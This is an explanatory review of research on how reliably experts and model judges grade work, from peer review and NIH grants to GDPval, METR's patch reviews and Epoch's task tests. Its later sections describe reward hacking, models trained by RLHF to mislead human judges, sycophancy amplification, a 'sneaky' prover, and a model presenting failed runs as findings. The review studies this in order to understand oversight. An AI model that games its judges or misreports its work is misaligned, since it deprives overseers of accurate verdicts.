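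Restriction of range weakens this conclusion but doesn't quite remove it. If scores follow a bell curve, cutting it at the 2014 acceptance rate leaves the accepted papers' scores about two thirds as spread out as the rejected papers' scores. Even if scores predicted citations equally well in both groups, this narrower spread would lower the correlation from 0.22 among rejected papers to about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation among accepted papers is 0.05, a little under two standard errors below 0.15. Reviewers may well have been worse at ranking the good papers, but chance could also explain the gap.

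Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and acceptance at NeurIPS probably attracts some citations by itself. Reviewers' other answers predicted citations better than their quality scores did. Among accepted papers, the correlation with citations was 0.16 for a separate rating of potential impact and 0.25 for reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and later attracts readers. If so, the reviews contained some information about future citations that the quality scores missed.

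### The dispute over medical research grants

Panels of scientists review grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and each application they discuss gets a percentile score. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these scores with the later output of more than 130,000 funded projects. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises their results: a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents. Li and Agha also found that scores were especially informative among the best-scored applications, whereas one would expect the opposite if experts could not rank excellent work.

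Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that the data included many grants with scores too poor to win funding under current conditions. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better and found that the percentile accounted for only about 1% of the variation in output. When one grant was taken from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but from the 3rd to the 20th percentile, scores barely predicted citations.

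The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. In data this large, a weak relationship between scores and output can noticeably shift average output even when scores are little better than chance at picking the more productive of two grants. In both, the very best scores do predict output, although Fang and colleagues find this only in a narrow band.

Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that manages most of these reviews, had already warned that studies of funded grants suffer from restriction of range. NIH funded only 17% of the new applications they examined, and 97% of the funded applications had percentiles of 30 or better. The results of Fang and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.09 between scores and output within the top fifth. That is compatible with a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 across all applications, depending on how output varies with the scores.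 Nobody can check this directly, because NIH didn't fund the rejected projects. NIH staff also negotiate changes to projects before funding them, so the panel may have scored a weaker version than the one that went ahead.

Even so, the practical finding of Fang and colleagues still holds. NIH's cut-off for funding usually lies between the 10th and 20th percentiles, so the panels have to discriminate within the range where their scores carry little information. The grants in that range also differed widely in what they produced. Half of the 102,740 grants earned at least 128 citations, yet 17% of those with a percentile of zero, the best possible, earned none. Some of this variation is due to luck, which no judge could have foreseen. But it means that mistakes among highly rated candidates can lead to large losses in quality, rather than the small ones that the model predicts when candidates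 are truly close.

### Replicating the panels

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 25 real proposals. They concluded that a proposal's result depended more on the reviewer than on the research. They estimated agreement between reviewers at zero, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper bound was 0.14. In Hamilton's (2018) report on the study, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, the researchers explained that each reviewer was self-consistent, but reviewers differed in how they converted a given number of weaknesses into a score.

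NIH had funded all 25 proposals, so they came from roughly the top 18% of applications. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) estimated agreement at above 0.6 in two sets of grant reviews that covered the full range of quality. When they kept only the best or only the worst proposals, estimates of zero became quite likely, partly because each proposal had few reviewers. Pier and colleagues' estimate of zero is therefore no evidence that grant reviewing as a whole is arbitrary.

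But Erosheva and colleagues also found that estimates of zero were more likely for the best proposals than for the worst. Restriction of range alone does not predict this difference. The best proposals may be closer together in quality, or reviewers may make larger errors when judging them. These data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Agreement is also low across the full range of quality. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of the usual three to five reviewers. It was lowest at the Foundation Dam, even though reviewers' scores for the same application were closest together there, about half a point from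 their average on a seven-point scale. Dam's applications all got similar scores, so even small disagreements could change their order. Specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, though funders may have sent them the hardest applications.

*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After the Pier group's panels discussed the proposals, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. Restriction of range cannot explain this difference, because a narrow range of quality would lower both of the later figures. Discussion made the members of each panel agree with one another without bringing the panels closer together, so agreement within a panel is poor evidence that another panel would reach the same verdict.

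### The same wine three times

One way to test judges without restriction of range is to give them the same thing more than once. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, did this from 2005 to 2008 with 65 to 70 expert judges a year. Each panel of four tasted 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored all three within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

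The three samples did not differ in quality, so the spread in a judge's scores measures random error directly. Hodgson found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that random error itself grows with excellence, as in Thurstone's example of specimens whose perceived quality varies more the better they are. The medals may exaggerate the effect, because a wine's scores can differ and still all be too low for a medal. Wine judging may also be a poor guide to how experts judge proofs or medical opinions.

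### When the judges are the author's peers

None of these studies involves work beyond the judges' own ability. NeurIPS reviewers are machine learning researchers, and NIH panels consist of scientists active in the applicants' fields. Because the judges are, on average, about as capable as the people they judge, the results cannot show how fast accuracy would fall as a capability gap widened. They do show that judges disagree a good deal even without a gap.

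Some of that disagreement would probably remain no matter how much the judges knew. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, co-authors disagreed about which of two papers they had written together was better roughly a third of the time. They knew the work as well as anybody, so they were probably weighing its merits differently. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' calibrated scores in 2014 came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

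Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, what the other committee had written about papers on which the two had disagreed. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and said the other committee was right in only 7%. Some disagreements did involve facts, though, with one committee finding an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

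A second committee exposes a flaw like that only if one committee finds it and the other misses it. When both miss it, they agree, and the decision counts as consistent in the experiment. If the work became too hard for the judges to follow, both committees would miss more of its flaws, and they could disagree less even as their decisions got worse.

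## How reliably experts grade professional work done by AI

AI models have only recently approached the level of human experts in most professions, so few studies have had experts grade AI work alongside their peers' work. These studies give some evidence on whether experts get worse at judging work as models catch up with them.

### A blind test in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. It contains 1,320 tasks based on real work by professionals, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task took them about seven hours.

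For the main results, OpenAI used a subset of 220 tasks. An expert from the relevant occupation received the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's deliverable 47.6% of the time. GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons, and the older GPT-4o won 12.5%. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

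The experts could sometimes guess which deliverables came from AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. If many experts recognised AI's work and marked it down for that reason, the win rates would be biased against AI.

Appearance also counted in the experts' grades. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, and Claude came out ahead. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files more thoroughly, mainly for formatting faults, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Clients care about layout too, so the experts were not necessarily wrong to reward it, unless a polished look kept them from noticing a wrong figure.

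To measure how far experts agree, Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with scores H₁ and H₂ on the same deliverable,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%, on a scale where identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a preference as 0.5. If there were no ties, that average would mean all three experts gave the same verdict on about 56% of the deliverables and split two to one on the rest. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, and its agreement with the experts was 65.7%.

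### Why agreement falls as models improve

Both kinds of agreement were highest for the least capable models. Agreement would fall as AI gets better even if experts' judgment stayed the same, so this pattern doesn't show that they become worse judges.

Graders who never look at the work can still agree often when the model is weak. If two such graders independently pick the model's deliverable with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². They agree 82% of the time if the model wins 10% of comparisons, because each usually picks the professional's deliverable, but only 50% of the time if it wins half.

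The next table adds graders with some skill. It assumes that a model's apparent advantage over the professional varies from task to task, that all graders share half of this variation, and that the other half is each grader's own random error. Only the model's average quality changes from row to row. The win rates are from GDPval, and the other columns are calculations that ignore ties.

| Model | Win rate | Agreement, guessing | Agreement, constant skill | Cohen's kappa, constant skill |
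| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% | 84% | 0.26 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% | 72% | 0.32 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% | 69% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% | 68% | 0.33 |

In the constant-skill figures, agreement drops by 16 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 although the graders are equally good throughout. These figures average 73%, not far from the 70.8% that Patwardhan and colleagues measured across the same four models and three others. Agreement on GPT-5's work would have to fall well below 68% to show that experts had become worse at grading. Even then, the cause could again be restriction of range, because GPT-5's deliverables may differ less in quality from the professionals'.

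Patwardhan and colleagues say the pattern arises because weaker models' work is easier to distinguish from a professional's and less likely to win. They don't correct for chance because, they argue, statistics such as Cohen's kappa apply less directly to verdicts with an ordered middle category. But a weighted version of kappa gives half credit for a tie, just as their formula does.

The correction matters a good deal here because a grader who always chose the professional's deliverable, without opening either file, would agree with the experts 71% of the time on average across the four models in the table, again ignoring ties. That is as often as the experts agreed with each other, and more often than the automated grader agreed with them. The figure would be lower for a model close to parity with the professionals, such as Claude Opus 4.1, so the automated grader's 65.7% is hard to interpret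 without knowing how often each model won.

### Persian idioms

The same effect appears in a very different task, translating idioms. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models on Persian idioms and proverbs. In one task, the models had to give Persian equivalents of English idioms. Two native speakers with expertise in figurative language independently labelled each answer as correct, incorrect (a real Persian idiom with the wrong meaning) or hallucinated (no such idiom exists). The table shows the results and the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label was used.

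| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Agreement, guessing | Actual agreement | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% | 50% | 90.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 31% | 46% | 91.2% | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 56% | 43% | 92.2% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | 62% | 48% | 88.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemma3-27B | 15% | 76% | 61% | 89.1% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.5% | 94% | 89% | 95.9% | 0.58 |

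The annotators agreed most often about Qwen3-235B, the weakest model, but their kappa was lowest there. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which was high because Qwen invented nearly all of its idioms and so nearly all the labels were "hallucinated". On a second task, where models had to supply an idiom for a given meaning, Qwen again had the highest agreement (94.0%) and the lowest kappa (0.58). That second kappa looks doubtful, because the published shares of labels for the task imply only about 54% agreement by chance, which would put kappa near 0.87. The translation figures don't have this problem.

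Hosseini and colleagues reasonably suggest that stronger models lower agreement by producing more borderline answers, which sound plausible but are subtly wrong. Their data give this idea little support. With Qwen excluded, agreement on translations was lowest for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma3-27B, two of the weaker models. On the other task, GPT-4.1 was the strongest model and had the second-highest agreement.

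Kappa is also an imperfect remedy. In the calculation for GDPval, it rises from 0.26 to 0.33 as the model approaches parity, even though the graders' skill stays the same. A low kappa for a very weak model therefore doesn't prove that people judged its work badly. To find out whether judging has become harder, we need ground truth, such as deliverables in which the experimenter has planted errors. GDPval has no such ground truth.

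### Second opinions on GPT-5's failures

Patwardhan and colleagues also took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and asked other experts how bad its work was. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. If the new experts had picked GPT-5 at its usual win rate regardless of the first verdict, the figure would have been 39%. The constant-skill model predicts 26%. However, the option to prefer GPT-5's version was worded as a disagreement with the first verdict, so the new experts knew that verdict, and some may have hesitated to contradict another expert.

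Graders judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings, and catastrophic in roughly 3%. The most common verdict was that GPT-5's deliverable was acceptable but the professional's was stronger. This fits the explanation that much of the disagreement comes from close comparisons, where a wrong verdict does little harm.

The exercise covered only GPT-5's losses, so it excluded any deliverable that won because the first expert overlooked a dangerous error. Re-examining the wins would be more informative, especially if the second experts had more time than the first.

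### The cost of a verdict

An expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a given task for the first time, about a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional needed to do the work. GPT-5 did the work in about four and a half minutes, so grading its output took 24 times as long as producing it.

The time experts spend on review limits how much time AI can save. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how fast an expert would work by letting the model try once, reviewing the result and doing the task personally if the result falls short. The expert would work at 0.87 times the normal speed with GPT-4o, because reviewing failures would take more time than the model saved, and at 1.12 times the normal speed with GPT-5. Even a model whose work always passed would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast if each review still took 109 minutes.

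The estimate assumes that the reviewer's verdict is right, leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and uses one average review time for all models. The saving would be smaller than estimated if better work takes longer to review because its faults are harder to find, and larger if reviewers get faster with practice, as Patwardhan and colleagues expect.

### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare experts' verdicts with an automatic check. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), which passes if the project's tests succeed. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for three of these projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR used agents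 built on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

METR also tested how consistent the maintainers were by mixing in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They thought most of the others were nearly good enough, rating about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Some rejections may be due to the artificial conditions, since the problems were old, standards may have changed, and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks.

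To adjust for this noise, METR divided the rate at which maintainers accepted each model's patches by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. The adjusted rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, so by a standard calculation the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The average gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end, so a gap remains either way. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers err only by rejecting good patches, when they presumably accept some bad ones too.

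The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates would be most relevant to whether judging gets harder if it widened as models improved. Between 2024 and 2025, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. METR calls this weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. In one of the three projects, the trend went the other way.

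The maintainers' objections did change from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the original problem. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality, for example by ignoring the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. As the obvious failures disappeared, verdicts depended more on matters about which maintainers can reasonably disagree.

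Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests taken from a project's own history may check for one particular change and reject other valid solutions. In METR's small check for this, maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 problems. OpenAI adds that flaws in evaluations have recently become easier to detect, which it links to better models. In this area, AI may be making checking easier as well as harder.

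The models might be able to satisfy a maintainer if they could revise their work. Each had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after feedback. But the maintainers found faults in code that had passed automatic grading, including code from the best models of the time.

### Work that no model did well enough

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs a similar test on newer models. Its staff give the models tasks they regularly do themselves, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grade the results with a rubric based on what they expect of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

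The October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, both averaging 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They were also close on Epoch's index of benchmark results, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Their successors also score about the same on the index, but experts could tell them apart. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

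If experts could no longer tell excellent work from work that merely looks excellent, we would expect the best models to pass at least some of these tasks, and two models with similar benchmark results to receive similar grades. A 17-point difference could arise because graders share a preference for one model's style, but that is less plausible when they can name the faults, as they could in the October round.

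One of those faults was subtle. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone reading only the conclusion could easily have believed it, but the graders caught the error by checking the experiment's setup. Another fault was obvious, as Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's house style.

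The graders' job in this test was easier than it will often be. They were judging work they do themselves, to a standard they had set, and Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, which leaves those where experts can still find fault. For example, it dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing such tasks makes the absence of any passes less striking. The difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger evidence, because removing mastered tasks would not by itself create it.

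Results on freelance projects are similar. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI's work with that of a paid professional, on projects ranging from architecture to video. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. By July 2026 the best agent, Claude Fable 5, did so on 15.8%. Evaluators thus recognised a sixfold improvement and still judged the AI's work inferior on 84% of projects. The index does not measure how many of the accepted projects had faults that the evaluators missed.

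### Models as graders of the same work

Models did worse than people at judging the work that Epoch tested. Hong found that models preferred their own output even when the human version was better. This bias may not shrink as models become more capable, since Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which the more capable ones were no less biased towards their own work.

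OpenAI's automated grader shows signs of the same bias. It agreed with experts less often when it graded the more capable OpenAI models. Part of that drop is expected, because experts also agreed less with one another about strong models. But the grader came closest to matching the experts' agreement with one another when it graded other companies' models, which suggests that GPT-5 scored work resembling its own too generously.

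## What happens to a judge's accuracy when models are trained to please the judge

When developers train a model on judges' verdicts, the model learns to produce whatever the judges reward, including work that they overrate. Judges can therefore become less accurate during training, even if the questions get no harder and the judges are just as careful. Grading a finished model does not have this effect, because the grades do not change the model.

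In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new outputs by predicting how much people would like them. They then train the original model to write outputs that score highly. They use a reward model because training needs far more judgments than they could afford to collect from people. Errors can arise when people misjudge the work or when the reward model mispredicts what people would choose.

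### Picking the best-rated draft

A developer can also use a reward model without training the original model further, by having the original model write n drafts and keeping the one with the highest rating (best-of-n sampling). In the model of a fallible judge, a rating is the draft's true quality plus the judge's error, so a draft can win because it is good or because the judge overrated it. The winner's error tends to grow with the number of drafts.

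Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for random error. If quality and error both follow bell curves, with variances Q and E, the share of a draft's above-average rating that reflects real quality is on average

Q / (Q + E).

When the variance in the drafts' quality (Q) equals the variance in the judge's errors, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. If a better model's drafts differ half as much in quality and the judge's errors vary as much as before, Q falls to a quarter and only a fifth of the advantage is real.

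Even so, picking from more drafts never lowers the expected quality in this case, but it can when the judge's errors are systematic. Suppose the quality of ordinary drafts averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A judge scores 99% of drafts perfectly, but the other 1% contain a persuasive fault that makes a draft of quality −2 look like a 5. The table compares this judge with one who makes random errors as large as the differences in quality.

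| Number of drafts | Winner's rating, random error | Winner's quality, random error | Winner's rating, persuasive fault | Winner's quality, persuasive fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.09 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.00 | −2.00 |

With 16 drafts, the two judges do about equally well. With 1,000, the judge who judges 99% of drafts correctly almost always picks a bad one, and the rating doesn't reveal this because it keeps rising. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty automatic checkers, similarly concludes that, in training, whether the model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

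### Where true quality stops rising

Gao and colleagues measured how far a developer can optimise a model for a high score before the true quality of its output falls. Asking people to judge the output at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. They then optimised a model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and scored its output with the gold model.

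The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from what it would originally have written. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold scores closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

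Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). If α stays the same, halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the quality reached there. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

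Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and at a higher level. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, a common precaution, had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the quality reached at a given distance from that behaviour.

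The experiment used small models that are now several generations old. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

A more serious limitation, and the main one Gao and colleagues name, is that the experiment left out human error. It treated the gold model as correct by definition, so it measured only the gap between the reward model and the gold model. Developers can narrow that gap by collecting fresh comparisons as the model being trained changes, but this doesn't help when people themselves prefer the worse output.

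### People with three minutes to decide

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model also makes people less accurate at judging its answers. People judged answers from the same model before and after RLHF, without being told which version had written them. In the reading task, QuALITY, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. In the programming task, APPS, it wrote a program, and a full set of tests that the judges did not see determined whether the program was correct.

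The reading judges were 35 native English speakers with relevant experience, and the programming judges were 10 students who knew Python well. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on verdicts about this kind of task and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated people fairly well, correlating with their verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person and another.

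| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper's headline increases, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted wrong answers about 60% more often after training. Judges approved more of the answers after training in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely rose.

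Judges used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they did not simply get careless. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the judges wrote. With the task-specific reward, judges did worse than a coin toss, which random error alone would not produce.

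The time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. The judges had three minutes for the passage, the question and the argument, and ten minutes for a program. On the reading task, they were close to guessing even before the models were trained to please them. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and are now far out of date. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an expert with several hours would do against a current model.

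### A replication with the whole story

The reading experiment has a more basic problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The trained model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model, which was given none of the passage, could only reward arguments that sounded good.

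When they reran the version with the general reward using the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. When they gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts.

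Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. The problem was milder in programming, where about a third of the task descriptions were cut short. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real judges can't check everything either. But their paper does not mention this and presents the training as standard practice.

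The human verdicts are still evidence that the trained model's answers misled people more easily. But the experiment gave the model almost no extra reward for being correct, so the verdicts are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. They are somewhat better evidence about tasks where judges can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive one. The experiment doesn't fully match those tasks either, because a very capable model might be able to find the right answer when its judge can't. Neither the original experiment nor the replication tested that case.

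Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and wrong answers misled people far less often than after training for approval. On the reading task, judges often found the model's explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure. An unsure judge can ask for more time or a second opinion, which a confidently mistaken judge has no reason to do.

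### When training amplifies a bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when training magnifies a bias in human preferences. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the result applies to any trait. Training makes a trait more common when responses with that trait are overrepresented among high-reward responses. Sycophancy falls if correct answers earn higher rewards on average and also dominate the very highest rewards.

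The size of the change also depends on how common the trait was before training. Suppose training triples the odds of a sycophantic answer. A model that gave such answers 20% of the time now gives them 43% of the time, while a model that started at 1% only reaches 3%. Training has less to amplify in a more capable model that rarely makes a mistake. But the odds grow exponentially with optimisation pressure. Five times the pressure multiplies them by 3⁵, or 243, and the model that started at 1% then gives sycophantic answers 71% of the time.

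The theorem assumes idealised training that reaches the best trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards were often higher for agreement than for correction, and that this predicted which way the models' behaviour changed.

### Rubrics and stronger judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives more recent evidence, though with models as judges. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and counted a mark as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

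With the weak judge, the share of wrong marks rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The gap between the judges was wider on answers written to satisfy them than on ordinary answers. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about two to four times as many criteria as the stronger one. Over the course of training, it gave about seven times as many wrong marks, by a somewhat stricter count.

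This probably reflects a real loss of quality as well as disagreement between judges. On HealthBench, the medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so a developer watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this kind of divergence to detect exploitation. A fixed bias in one judge adds a constant to the gap between two judges' scores, so a widening gap is a sign that the model is learning to please one of them.

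Using a better judge does not fix a bad rubric. When the three reference models graded answers from the stronger judge's medical run by the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they compared the same answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. This is probably because the rubrics gave little weight to avoiding faults. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training, and *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

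The reference models could share blind spots with the judges they were used to check, and the main experiments had only one training run each. These experiments are still the clearest demonstration here that training can make a fixed judge progressively less reliable.

### Training models to write work that people can check

Developers can also reward a model for making its errors easier to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, learned to predict which were correct. The prover earned rewards in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so. The researchers then trained the verifier on both kinds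 of solution and repeated the process.

Over the rounds of training, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky ones. The prover was trained only against a small verifier, so people and the verifier evidently share some weaknesses. This is encouraging for developers who want to use small models in place of human checkers, but it also means a model trained to please an automated judge may learn to mislead people.

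Kirchner and colleagues found that training only for correct answers gave the highest accuracy but made solutions hard for people to follow. Training for checkable solutions kept them readable but led to lower accuracy, about 60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee's (2026) *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

Kim and Lee avoid the loss of solver accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their test the pair scored 56.9%, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained in the older way. The models were small and old, and no people tested whether the rewritten solutions were easier to check. An early trial with a verifier a third of the size improved the solutions only slightly, so the approach may work less well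 when the capability gap is wide.

Another approach is to penalise the errors that people are most likely to miss. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) applies this to models that answer questions about images. The researchers measured how accurately people could check answers to each question, then penalised wrong answers more heavily on the questions where people were less accurate. Three models trained this way became more accurate than with ordinary training, including on the questions where errors were hard to spot. In a blinded study, people also found the remaining errors easier to detect.

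All of these methods use known correct answers during training. That requirement is reasonable in school mathematics, but on tasks that nobody can check, developers would have to hope that habits learned on checkable problems carry over.

### Whether more capable models make it worse

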